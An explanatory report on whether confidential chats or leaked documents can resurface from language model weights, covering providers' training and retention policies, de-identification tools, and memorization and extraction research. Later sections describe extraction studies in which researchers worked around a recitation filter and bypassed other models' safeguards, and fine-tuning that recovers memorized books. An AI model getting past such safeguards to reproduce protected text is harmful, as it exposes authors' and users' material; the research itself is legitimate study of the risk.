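# Whether confidential material sent or leaked to an AI provider can resurface from a model's weights

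## What would it mean for confidential material to resurface from a model?

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models as chatbots and coding assistants, and many people give them material they would never publish, such as source code, draft contracts, medical histories and unfinished research. Providers use some of what they receive to train later models. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. The worry is that a later model may reveal some of this material to a stranger who asks an ordinary question, either by repeating the exact wording or by giving away an idea, such as a method or a business plan.

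In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) asked whether confidential material might resurface in three ways. He was writing on 8 September 2026, as a dispute broke out over whether two mathematicians' private drafts had helped OpenAI's model solve a famous problem about fluid flow. First, if one of his API keys (a password that one program uses to gain access to another) slipped into a session with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a model might later give it to someone who asked for an API key. Second, if he discussed new directions for his company with ChatGPT, a competitor might learn of them six months later by asking "what might company X plan to do next?" Third, if ChatGPT helped him solve part of a great mathematical problem, his work might shape a later model that helped someone else finish first. Someone at OpenAI once told Willison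 that the company calls the first case the "regurgitation" problem and takes great pains to prevent it, but would not describe how.

In a hypothetical case, a chemist at a coatings firm discovers that using an additive at a specific temperature doubles the life of a protective coating. The firm keeps the additive and temperature secret. She pastes her notes into a chatbot and asks for a tidy report. Could a stranger get these details out of a later model, and what would have to happen first?

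### How developers train a model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as the strengths of the connections in a network of simple processing units. The model handles text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the". To write, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

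At the start of training, the model's predictions are close to random. The training program runs the model on a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

Developers first collect the training data and clean it, which includes filtering out harmful pages and deleting duplicates. In pre-training, the model then learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, much of it from the web. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on sample questions with good answers, on people's ratings of its replies, and on mathematics or coding tasks in which correct results earn a reward. Fine-tuning is the general term for further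 training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data.

Conversations with users typically enter a model's training data during post-training. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what language models memorize, notes that developers may take sample prompts from real user requests and ratings from real users. The chemist's notes would therefore probably enter late in training, in a much smaller pool of data than the web pages used earlier.

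### Why a chat does not change the model at once

Training stops before the public gets the model. Willison (2024) explains in *Training is not the same as chatting* that the model then works like a function with no memory of its own. Each time the user sends a message, the software feeds in the whole conversation, and the model computes a continuation. A new chat includes nothing from earlier ones. Willison quotes an Anthropic engineer, Jason Clinton, who describes the model as a static file that tens of thousands of identical servers load and never alter. While the chemist is chatting, her notes are part of the model's input and affect the replies she gets. They don't change the weights, so a stranger who uses the same model an hour later cannot get the notes from the weights.

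In March 2023, David C and Paul J, technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *ChatGPT and large language models* that a query does not enter the model for others to find. But they added that the provider stores the query and will almost certainly use it at some point to develop the service or the model. The risk is that confidential material in the query could resurface from the next version of the model.

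The provider decides how soon to release the next version of a model, and the gap can be short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains its coding model on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result, and it can release a new version as often as every five hours. *CLaaS*, by Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), presents a research system that updates the weights in the background while the model is working. So "it does not learn from your chat" is true of most chatbots, but a provider could decide to run one differently.

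A chat can also reach other people by routes that bypass the weights:

- Retrieval is the looking up of stored documents or web pages while the system answers, so a stranger could see the chemist's notes if the system searches a folder that holds them.
- Saved memory carries details from one chat into the same user's later chats (by June 2025 ChatGPT was drawing on users' earlier conversations in this way, as Willison reported), which exposes them to anyone else who uses the account.
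- A shared link puts a conversation at a web address that outsiders may find.
- In a breach, an attacker or a careless employee exposes the chats that the provider has stored.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, mention that public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok. They argue that privacy researchers have paid too much attention to memorization and too little to other ways these systems expose people's data. This is a good point for someone deciding what to paste into a chatbot, because a breach can expose the full transcript even if no model was trained on it. Their argument doesn't settle what confidential material might be recovered from the weights.

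### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized particular training data if its weights hold that data in some recoverable form. Extraction occurs when someone gets the model to output that data.

When a model memorizes exact wording, it gives that wording an extremely high probability. Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, compare this to a loaded die that lands on three 95 per cent of the time. The probability of each token matters a great deal over a long passage, because the probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it reproduces a 50-token passage in full about 60 per cent of the time. At 0.5 per token, the chance is below one in a quadrillion. Lemley and Cooper gave the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" to Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights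 Meta has published, and had the software take the most probable token at every step. The output was verbatim text from the first Harry Potter novel. Chatbots often draw tokens at random according to their probabilities instead, so the same question can produce different answers from unchanged weights.

Extracting text from a model proves that the model memorized it. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues that text that comes out of a model must be encoded in its parameters, or weights: "There is nowhere else it could be." This holds only if the text is too long or unusual to arise by chance and neither the prompt nor retrieval supplied it.

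A failed attempt at extraction proves much less than a successful one. Hartmann and colleagues observe that tests find only what known methods can extract, so they understate what the weights hold. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore define memorization to include data that someone could reconstruct by examining the model through any means. A commercial product's filters may also hold back a passage that the underlying model has memorized. Information that is in the weights but does not appear in a model's usual answers is called latent knowledge.

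OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". This is a fair description of the format. No file inside the model contains the chemist's notes, and even the people who build a model generally cannot point to the weights that encode a given text. But the wording can still sometimes come back, as the Harry Potter result shows. The writer Ted Chiang once likened ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, a compressed picture, of all the text on the web, and Cooper and Grimmelmann accept the comparison but add that some parts of the picture are sharp.

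### Wording, facts and ideas

A model can also reveal confidential material in different words. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) distinguishes verbatim memorization, where the model reproduces a training passage exactly, from factual memorization, where it can answer questions about the content. For example, a model trained on an encyclopedia-style article about cats' eyes may be able to explain why cats see well in the dark. The paper notes that models very often learn a fact without memorizing any of the documents that contain it verbatim.

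Hartmann and colleagues treat ideas, such as reinforcing concrete with steel, as another kind of content a model might memorize, though they admit that the line between an idea and a fact is hard to draw. A model memorizes an idea when it stores what a text conveys without its wording. They warn that a firm that uses a chatbot to research technical questions about an unannounced product could leak the idea if the provider trains on its queries. In 2023, however, they knew of no research that looked specifically at whether models memorize ideas.

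The chemist's notes contain sentences, a fact about her firm and a recipe. What a stranger types into the later model affects which of these they might get.

A stranger could type the opening words of the chemist's notes and let the model continue. Researchers commonly test for verbatim memorization this way. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) gives the example of the prompt "My phone number is", which yields the number that followed those words in the training data. The method is sensitive, but it assumes that the stranger already has part of the secret document. Some openings are easy to guess, such as the label before a password in a settings file, but the first line of a chemist's private notes is hard to guess.

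A competitor is more likely to ask what the chemist's firm is working on. Asking requires only the firm's name, but the model can't answer from its weights unless they connect that name with the project. If she never mentioned her employer, or if the provider removed names before training (called de-identifying the data), there may be no such connection. The additive and the temperature would still be in the training data, because they identify nobody.

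The stranger may also ask how to make a coating last longer without ever having heard of the firm. The training data contains much other material on coatings, so the model may well give textbook advice instead of the secret. If it does name the additive, it may have memorized the notes, or it may have worked out the answer from published chemistry. Hartmann and colleagues stress that a correct answer does not by itself show which of these happened. This prompt could do the firm the most harm and would leave the least evidence.

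Questions about the firm or about coatings are examples of ordinary prompting, which means asking a deployed model what a normal user might ask, without tricks to defeat its safeguards or access to its internals.

### Two meanings of "leaked"

People say a secret has "leaked" to an AI company in two different situations. In one, an insider types it into a chatbot, as the chemist did. A single provider then holds it, under whatever terms the user accepted, and if it enters training at all, it will probably do so in the later stages.

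In the other, somebody posts the secret online and a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects it. Any number of developers may then use it for pre-training, and none of them has promised the firm anything. Deleting the page may come too late. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accidentally publishes a private cryptographic key on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and quickly removes it; a model could still retain the key indefinitely. They give the same warning about secrets that criminals steal and publish. In such cases the model is rarely the only problem, since anyone who visited the page could also have read the secret.

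### The chain of conditions

For the additive and the temperature to travel from the chemist's chat to a stranger through the weights, five things must happen:

1. The provider keeps the notes after the chat.
2. The provider chooses them for training, and its filters leave the secret in.
3. Training stores the secret in the weights, as wording or as an idea.
4. Somebody's prompt brings it out, past any filter on the answers.
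5. The person who reads the answer can recognise it as something more than a guess.

The probability that all five steps happen is the product of their probabilities, each calculated assuming the earlier steps have happened. With even odds at every step, a figure chosen only for illustration, the secret would leak about 3 per cent of the time. If any step is impossible, the secret can't leak by this route, so a provider that deletes the notes at once prevents such a leak regardless of what its models can memorize.

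The multiplication can also be misleading because a popular chatbot answers a great many questions. If each relevant answer has an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing the secret, then after a million such answers, the chance that at least one person has received it is about 63 per cent.

A person who receives confidential material from a model still has to recognize it. Language models also produce plausible falsehoods, and a secret additive in a list of ten suggestions looks much like the other nine. Anyone can check an API key by trying it, while a coating recipe takes laboratory work. But a competitor who does that work and gets a coating that lasts twice as long benefits without needing to know where the advice came from. The firm that developed the recipe would have a harder time proving the source, because it would see only that a rival had a better coating, and the rival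 might have found the additive unaided.

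## Does what people send to an AI provider end up in training?

The chemist's notes can reach a later model only if the provider keeps them and then trains on them. Whether it may do so depends largely on her type of account. OpenAI may train on the notes if she used a personal ChatGPT account and never changed the settings, but it excludes them by default if her firm pays for a business account. Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which runs the coding assistant Copilot, make a similar distinction. All four companies publish much less about how they choose chats for training and what training data they make from them.

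### Personal and business accounts

OpenAI reserves the right to train on what people type into its services for individuals, such as ChatGPT and Codex, unless they opt out. On personal accounts, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). Google's chatbot Gemini has a comparable setting called Keep Activity, also on by default, which lets Google save chats and train on them. If a user turns it off, Google promises not to train on future chats unless the user sends feedback, according to a clause of its privacy notice quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms.

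Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used to train on consumer chats only if the user had turned training on. It changed this policy in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August. Existing users of the Free, Pro and Max plans had until 8 October to decide whether to allow training, and after that date they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. The new terms covered only new chats and old ones that the user resumed. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, logged it as a move from opt-in to opt-out for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to companies' terms. Both descriptions are fair, because Anthropic did ask everyone but, on Wheeler's reading, a person who accepts the terms and leaves the setting alone has agreed to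 training.

GitHub made a similar move the next spring. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows it, from 24 April, to train on what users of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans type and receive, along with code snippets and "associated context", unless they opt out. This context includes filenames and the structure of the user's code repository, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, so users may share more than they type. GitHub can pass the data to Microsoft, its owner, but not to outside model providers. The Decoder also reports that GitHub wants the data because, in internal tests, training on Microsoft employees' data led users to accept more of Copilot's suggestions.

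By default, providers do not train on business customers' data. OpenAI excludes data from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces and from its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives the same default for Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, and GitHub's change did not affect Copilot Business or Enterprise. BAA Atlas' *Does Google Gemini train on your data?*, a third-party summary, reports that data from Google's Workspace accounts is neither used for training nor reviewed by humans. Organisations can still choose to share data. For example, OpenAI lets API customers contribute their inputs, outputs and fine-tuning data.

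The user's plan determines which terms apply. An engineer who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from her own Pro account falls under the consumer terms, even if the code belongs to her company. If she runs it through her company's API account, the commercial terms apply.

### What an opt-out leaves in place

An opt-out mostly affects future training. OpenAI promises that once a user opts out, it will not train on new conversations. Anthropic's promise also covers earlier material, which it will not use in future training if a user turns training off or deletes the chat. But according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the data stays in training runs already in progress and in models that have finished training, so no setting can remove the chemist's notes if they went into a training run last month.

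When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic may also train on conversations that users rate, and it stores each one in full for up to five years. It applies this rule to business accounts too, though the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can disable the buttons. So the chemist could turn training off, paste in her recipe, and still make it available for training by clicking thumbs up because she liked the layout of a table.

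Some uses of conversations continue whatever settings the user chooses. According to the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may analyse conversations flagged for safety review and use them to train models for the team that enforces its rules. Google states that its activity settings do not control the processing of chats "to create anonymized data to improve Google services". Google also promises not to train on chats while Keep Activity is off, so this data may be only usage statistics, but the wording allows for more.

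In September 2026 users also argued about whether OpenAI's training switch stays off. The AI Downside, an anonymous site, collected posts from a thread on the forum Hacker News in which people said they had found the switch back on after an app update or a change of plan. Others, several of them in the European Union, said theirs had stayed off for months or years. OpenAI said it respects opt-outs but did not explain the reports. The posts are unverified and contradict one another, so they are weak evidence of a fault and no evidence that OpenAI turned the switch back on deliberately.

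A second complaint was that OpenAI offers two opt-outs, one in the app and one in a privacy portal, and some people feared they needed both. OpenAI replied that either is enough. However, its coding tool, Codex, has a separate control for training on "full environments", which neither opt-out changes.

### How long providers keep chats

Storage periods limit how long a secret remains at risk of entering a new model. The table compares these periods for personal accounts on the three chatbots. The Gemini periods come from ConductAtlas' *Three-Year Conversation Retention Period* and a March 2025 version of Google's privacy notice.

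| Chatbot | Storage when training is on | Shortest storage on offer | After the user deletes a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No fixed limit for training data; OpenAI keeps it as long as "reasonably necessary" | Up to 30 days, for a temporary chat | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account |
| Claude | Up to five years, in de-identified form | 30 days, with training off | Anthropic deletes it from its storage systems within 30 days and leaves it out of future training |
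| Gemini | 18 months by default, up to three years | Up to 72 hours, with Keep Activity off | Copies that human reviewers have seen stay for up to three years |

In two of these cases, users can no longer delete a chat once the provider has cut the link between it and them. Google keeps reviewed chats apart from the user's account, so deleting the account's activity does not delete them. OpenAI's exception for de-identified chats works in a similar way. This is reasonable for someone worried about embarrassment, because the surviving copy no longer has their name on it. But it leaves the chemist worse off, because her recipe remains in a copy she can't delete.

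Legal demands can also override the usual retention periods. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) objects to the newspaper's demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Such a demand exposes chats to lawyers but doesn't put them into a model's weights. Some firms negotiate contracts under which the provider stores nothing, which removes the risk of both legal exposure and training.

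### Who reads the chats

In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. His story for the news site 404 Media drew on leaked internal documents and on prompts that the site had seen. The contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies, partly to make it flatter its users less and stop describing itself as if it were human. They may see whole conversations but not usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can still get through.

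The reviewers can sometimes also see, above the prompt, a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which may show past uses of the chatbot and roughly where the person lives (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). If the summary mentioned industrial coatings and a small town, someone in the trade might be able to identify the chemist's firm.

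Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also has people review chats from users who have the training setting on, and says it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that reviewers see some saved chats. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about human review, the company did not answer, and it pointed to a help page only after the story had run. By December 2026, OpenAI's page on consumer data listed improving models among the reasons its staff and contractors may read chats, except where the user has opted out. OpenAI also advises people there not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used".

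Constantin argues that European law required OpenAI to inform people when it collected their chats, citing a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. In her reading, this duty applies whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt. However, the duty concerns personal data, and a temperature setting for a coating is probably not personal data.

Contractors probably read only a small share of chats. Suppose 500 reviewers each read 100 conversations a day, five days a week, for a total of 250,000 a week. Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million, so if each had just one conversation a week, reviewers would see about one in 3,600. The reviewer numbers are invented, and OpenAI may not choose conversations at random; a detailed technical one could be more useful to it than a request for a birthday poem. Software can process the chats that nobody reads, so they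 may still be used for training.

If a contractor reads the chemist's notes, a stranger has learned the recipe, whether or not a model memorizes it. OpenAI binds its contractors to confidentiality and logs their access. A firm has to weigh this risk whenever it trusts another company's staff with confidential material.

### From a stored chat to a training example

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* has a two-sentence section on what this process looks like. OpenAI says there that it retains certain data and takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets, and that the data helps it understand what users need. The section doesn't specify what share of eligible chats OpenAI uses, how it chooses them, or whether it looks for unusual or expert material.

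OpenAI also doesn't say whether a chat enters post-training as an example to imitate, a rated reply, or a request reused for a rewarded practice task. This affects what might leak. The chemist asked for a tidy report, and a good report repeats the additive and the temperature, so a model trained to imitate it is trained on the secret itself. If the reply is rated, even just for tone, the developer may still use the score to adjust the weights on the reply's full text. In a practice task, the request would contain the recipe, and the model would probably repeat it in its attempts. If the developer keeps only a general lesson, such as "put the results in a table", the recipe is left out.

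Developers can also rewrite material before training on it. OpenAI increasingly trains on synthetic data, which is text generated by its own models, and says this can help protect privacy. It does not specify whether any of that text is based on users' chats. If it is, the rewriting might change every sentence of a user's notes but leave the method they describe intact.

The delay before a new model appears is just as hard to predict. Cursor, the coding company that retrains on live use, can release a new version within five hours. Under Anthropic's five-year storage period, a chat sent in December 2026 might not enter a training run until late 2031. By then, a plan for a spring 2027 product launch would be worthless to a competitor, but a coating recipe might still be very valuable.

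### What removing names leaves behind

Providers protect the people in their data in two ways. They separate chats from the accounts that produced them, which Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes as automatically de-linking chats from the user's ID, such as an email address. They also search the text itself and remove identifying details, since a chat with no account attached may still end with its author's signature.

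OpenAI has published a tool for the second job, called Privacy Filter, and uses a version of it internally. It is a small language model that labels every token of a text in a single pass and then marks the stretches to mask. It looks for eight kinds of information: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and "secrets". The "secrets" label covers passwords and API keys, but not trade secrets.

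OpenAI demonstrates the filter on a short business email in which Maya Chen writes to Jordan about the timeline for a second-quarter rollout and confirms a product's launch date. The filter masks both names, the date, a project file number, the email address and the phone number. It leaves the subject line, the rollout and the fact that a launch is scheduled. None of the eight categories covers company names, so the published filter would have no label for the firm's name if the email had included it. The version OpenAI uses internally may differ.

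The filter would also leave the chemist's recipe in her notes, though this isn't a defect in the tool. Phone numbers have a recognizable format, but a temperature in a secret recipe looks the same as one in a textbook, and telling them apart would require knowledge of what is already common in the industry. Technical content is also much of what makes the chats useful for training. OpenAI's stated goal is for its models to "learn about the world, not about private individuals", and how coatings behave is a fact about the world.

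Of the three cases Willison raised, filtering helps most with the API key, little with a company's plans, and hardly at all with a step in a mathematical proof.

The filter is imperfect even for names and keys. It found about 98 per cent of the personal information in a standard test set. At that rate, it would miss about 20,000 details in a million chats that each contained one. It can perform much worse on unfamiliar material. For one specialised kind of text, its combined score for finding the right details and masking nothing else started at 54 per cent and reached 96 only after further training. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and "is not an anonymization tool".

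### Leaked pages that crawlers collect

Confidential material can also reach a developer that the material's owner has never dealt with. OpenAI trains on web pages that are free and open to anyone. It says it does not intentionally collect from paywalled sources or from the dark web, where criminals often post stolen files. It also filters out sites that compile personal information. Anthropic says its crawler avoids password-protected pages and obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what crawlers may not copy. Anthropic also obtains datasets gathered by others, so it can receive pages its own crawler never visited.

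Chatbot users have put a good deal of private material on the open web through the links that let them share conversations. Google had indexed nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, according to 404 Media's *Google Is Exposing Peoples’ ChatGPT Secrets*. They included drafts of confidential contracts for named companies and what one user claimed was OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement, according to Dataconomy. A researcher later found more than 130,000 conversations with Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and other chatbots on the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages, as 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reported. The two figures may overlap. Anyone could read these conversations, but the figures do not establish that any developer trained on them.

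The opt-outs do not cover these cases. Suppose the chemist turns off training in ChatGPT and then sends a colleague a shared link to the conversation. If the link becomes public and a crawler copies the page, another developer may train on it as ordinary web text, because her opt-out applies only to OpenAI.

Crawler rules do not help her much either, because whoever runs the website sets them. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it would honour a common robots.txt signal, so that a site can refuse training by all participating companies at once. The scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI expected to need some months to implement it. A publisher can use it to protect its articles, but if a disgruntled employee posts a firm's recipe on a public forum, the firm cannot edit the forum's robots.txt, and the forum's owner may not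 know that the recipe is there.

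## When does a model repeat its training text word for word?

A model never repeats most of its training text word for word. How likely it is to repeat a given passage depends mainly on how many times the passage appears in the training data, how large the model is, how much of the passage the prompt supplies, and how late in training the passage comes. The best-known cases of extraction involve famous novels, which appear in the data many times, while the chemist's notes might appear once.

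### Why training stores some passages exactly

Suppose the chemist's notes give the secret temperature as 143 degrees. During training, the program gives each of the model's token predictions a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p was 0.99, the penalty is about 0.01 bits. If p was 0.001, it is about 10 bits. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty.

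A model can predict much of the notes from general patterns of grammar and chemistry, which make some words more likely than others. But nothing else in the training data points to 143 in particular, so the penalty on that number can fall only if the weights store something specific to these notes.

Each adjustment is small, and later training on a great deal of other text, including text about coatings cured at other temperatures, shifts many of the same weights again. If the notes appear again, the program adjusts the weights to make 143 more likely. After enough repetitions, the model gives a high probability to every token in the passage and can reproduce it word for word. A passage that appears late in training is more likely to be retained, because less training follows to undo the adjustments.

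Larger models have more weights in which to store such details. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. The largest, with 12 billion weights, repeated about three times as much of a sample of that data as the smallest, with 70 million.

A longer prompt also makes repetition more likely, since fewer passages share a long opening than a short one. But the prompt has to be accurate. When Zhang and colleagues inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped tokens in the prompts, the models' scores fell by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 for memorized passages and hardly changed for others. So someone who half-remembers the opening of a secret document may get nothing from a model that would continue the document if given the exact opening.

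### The standard test, and why short matches prove little

Researchers usually test for verbatim memorization by giving a model 50 tokens of known training text and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 38 words, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

The length of a match matters because a model can get a few words right by luck. Suppose a model has never seen a passage but still guesses each next word correctly one time in five, because English is fairly predictable. It will match five words in a row about once in 3,000 attempts, but 37 words in a row only about once in 70 trillion trillion.

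Some long passages are predictable too, such as a list that counts upwards. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web text, then ran a similar test on the training text and on text the models had never seen. With a large enough training set, the success rate was almost the same on both. The remaining matches came from the models' general ability to predict text. A careful test therefore needs a comparison with text the model can't have memorized.

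The test can also miss text that is in the weights. Given 50 tokens of a novel, a chatbot may comment on them even though the underlying model could have continued the story. A single attempt may fail by chance if the software picks tokens at random.

If each attempt has a probability q of producing the passage, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

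1 − (1 − q)^n

Here 1 − q is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − q)^n is the chance that all n attempts fail. A 90 per cent chance of at least one success takes about 2,300 attempts if q is 0.001, and about 2.3 billion if q is one in a billion. Repeating the attempt makes no difference if the software always picks the most probable token, because every attempt then gives the same answer.

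A researcher who has the original text can quickly search 2,300 answers for it, but a competitor looking for the chemist's recipe could not, because they wouldn't have the original to compare against.

### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues also measured how much information a model's weights can store. They trained small models, mostly with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them.

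Memorization is measured by the number of bits the model saves when used to compress the strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Specifying one of 2,048 options takes 11 bits, so a string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model gives the correct string a probability of one half, identifying it takes only one more bit, so the model has memorized the other 703.

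As the researchers added strings, the total that each model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. On real text, models also memorized until they were nearly full, then got better at predicting text they hadn't seen. One theory is that a full model can improve only by learning what passages have in common, so that it can use the same stored information for many of them.

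The limit leaves very little capacity for each document on average. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each token of training text. A document of 1,000 tokens, about a page and a half, would get about two bits, enough to record the answers to two yes-or-no questions.

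However, the average is misleading because training does not divide the space equally among documents. If storing a 1,000-token document word for word takes 3,000 bits (a round figure for illustration), the same model could hold nearly 10 million documents in full and nothing of the other 15 billion. A real model also needs space for grammar and general knowledge, and it holds some documents in part, but it could still have a low average while recalling millions of pages perfectly.

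Secrets can also be much smaller than the documents that contain them. If the chemist's additive is one of about 1,000 candidates and the temperature one of about 250, specifying both takes about 18 bits. The model would need more bits to connect them with coatings, but far fewer than to store her notes. So capacity alone can't rule out that a model has kept the recipe. The 3.6-bit figure is also extrapolated from small models and random strings.

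### What happens when researchers control the number of copies

It is hard to tell whether an ordinary model memorized a passage because the passage appeared often in the training text or just because it is easy to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, separated the two causes by training pairs of models on the same web text, with extra passages inserted for one model in each pair. The extra passages included extracts from books and Wikipedia, made-up biographies, chat logs and exam questions. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The main models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

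More copies led to more memorization, and the larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one. For Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-weight model with the smaller training set began to reproduce the wording measurably at 16 copies. At four copies it did not, although it gave those passages a higher probability than it would have without training on them. On some sets of exam questions, a single copy was enough to improve the model's answers. A text can therefore affect the weights even when it appears in the training data far too few times for anyone to extract its wording.

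When Wei and colleagues inserted the same passages into five times as much other text, the models memorized less on nearly every test, an effect they call dilution. If only the proportion mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in the 15 trillion training tokens of the model Morris and colleagues describe. The true number for a commercial model could be much lower, because the largest models have far more than 8 billion weights and larger models memorize from fewer copies.

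The timing of the copies also had a strong effect. When all the copies fell in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they all fell in the last quarter, it memorized more than if the copies had been spread throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers put sensitive data early in training so that the model has time to forget it.

The biographies show how much the prompt matters. Each gave details such as a person's birthplace, university, email address and date of birth. After training on 16 copies, the 8-billion-weight model could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it was considerably less accurate if the prompt contained only the name. The chat logs leaked less. Given a description of someone's personality and ten usernames, the best model picked the right username 34 per cent of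 the time after training on 64 copies, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the identical copies of each biography with paraphrases. The models still learned the personal details. With many versions in training, the 8-billion-weight model was even better at answering from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies. But models trained on paraphrases of an exam question failed to answer the original. So paraphrases can teach a model facts, though not reliably, and rewording a document before training may not protect what it says.

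### Whole books from commercial chatbots

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether four AI models in public use would reproduce memorized text from 13 books. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If that worked, they kept asking for more. They counted only closely matching blocks of at least 100 words, in the right order, which makes coincidence very unlikely.

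Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request immediately. Gemini reproduced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 70.3 per cent. Gemini's longest reproduced block was 9,070 words, and its whole run cost $2.44. The opening request to Gemini was plain, but the service's filter against reciting copyrighted text later began to return empty replies, so the researchers adjusted their requests and settings to avoid it. They had to bypass the safeguards of the other two models to extract anything.

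Most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered at most 10 per cent of the text. This probably overstates what an average book would yield, because the researchers mainly picked books that another model had already memorized heavily, and they generally reported their best run. One novel, *The Duchess War*, didn't get past the first step with any of the four models. Neither did a novel published after the models' training ended, which is some evidence that the method doesn't find memorization where there is none.

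Grok reproduced only 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*, but that is about 3,700 words. After the word-for-word text ended, the models often continued with the same characters and events in new wording, which the researchers did not count.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a March 2026 paper by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, suggested that the problem was much larger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave the models summaries of passages from books left out of the fine-tuning. By their measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words.

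Fine-tuning a model on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made it reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, while computer-generated stories worked much less well. Liu and colleagues conclude that the other authors' books were already in the weights from pre-training and that fine-tuning on real literature made them accessible again.

They found support for this in Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta publishes with and without assistant training. On the books they tested, the version without it scored as high as 92 per cent. The assistant version scored between about 10 and 25 per cent, rising to between 50 and 80 after fine-tuning on Murakami. If the scores are even roughly right, post-training had hidden the text without removing it.

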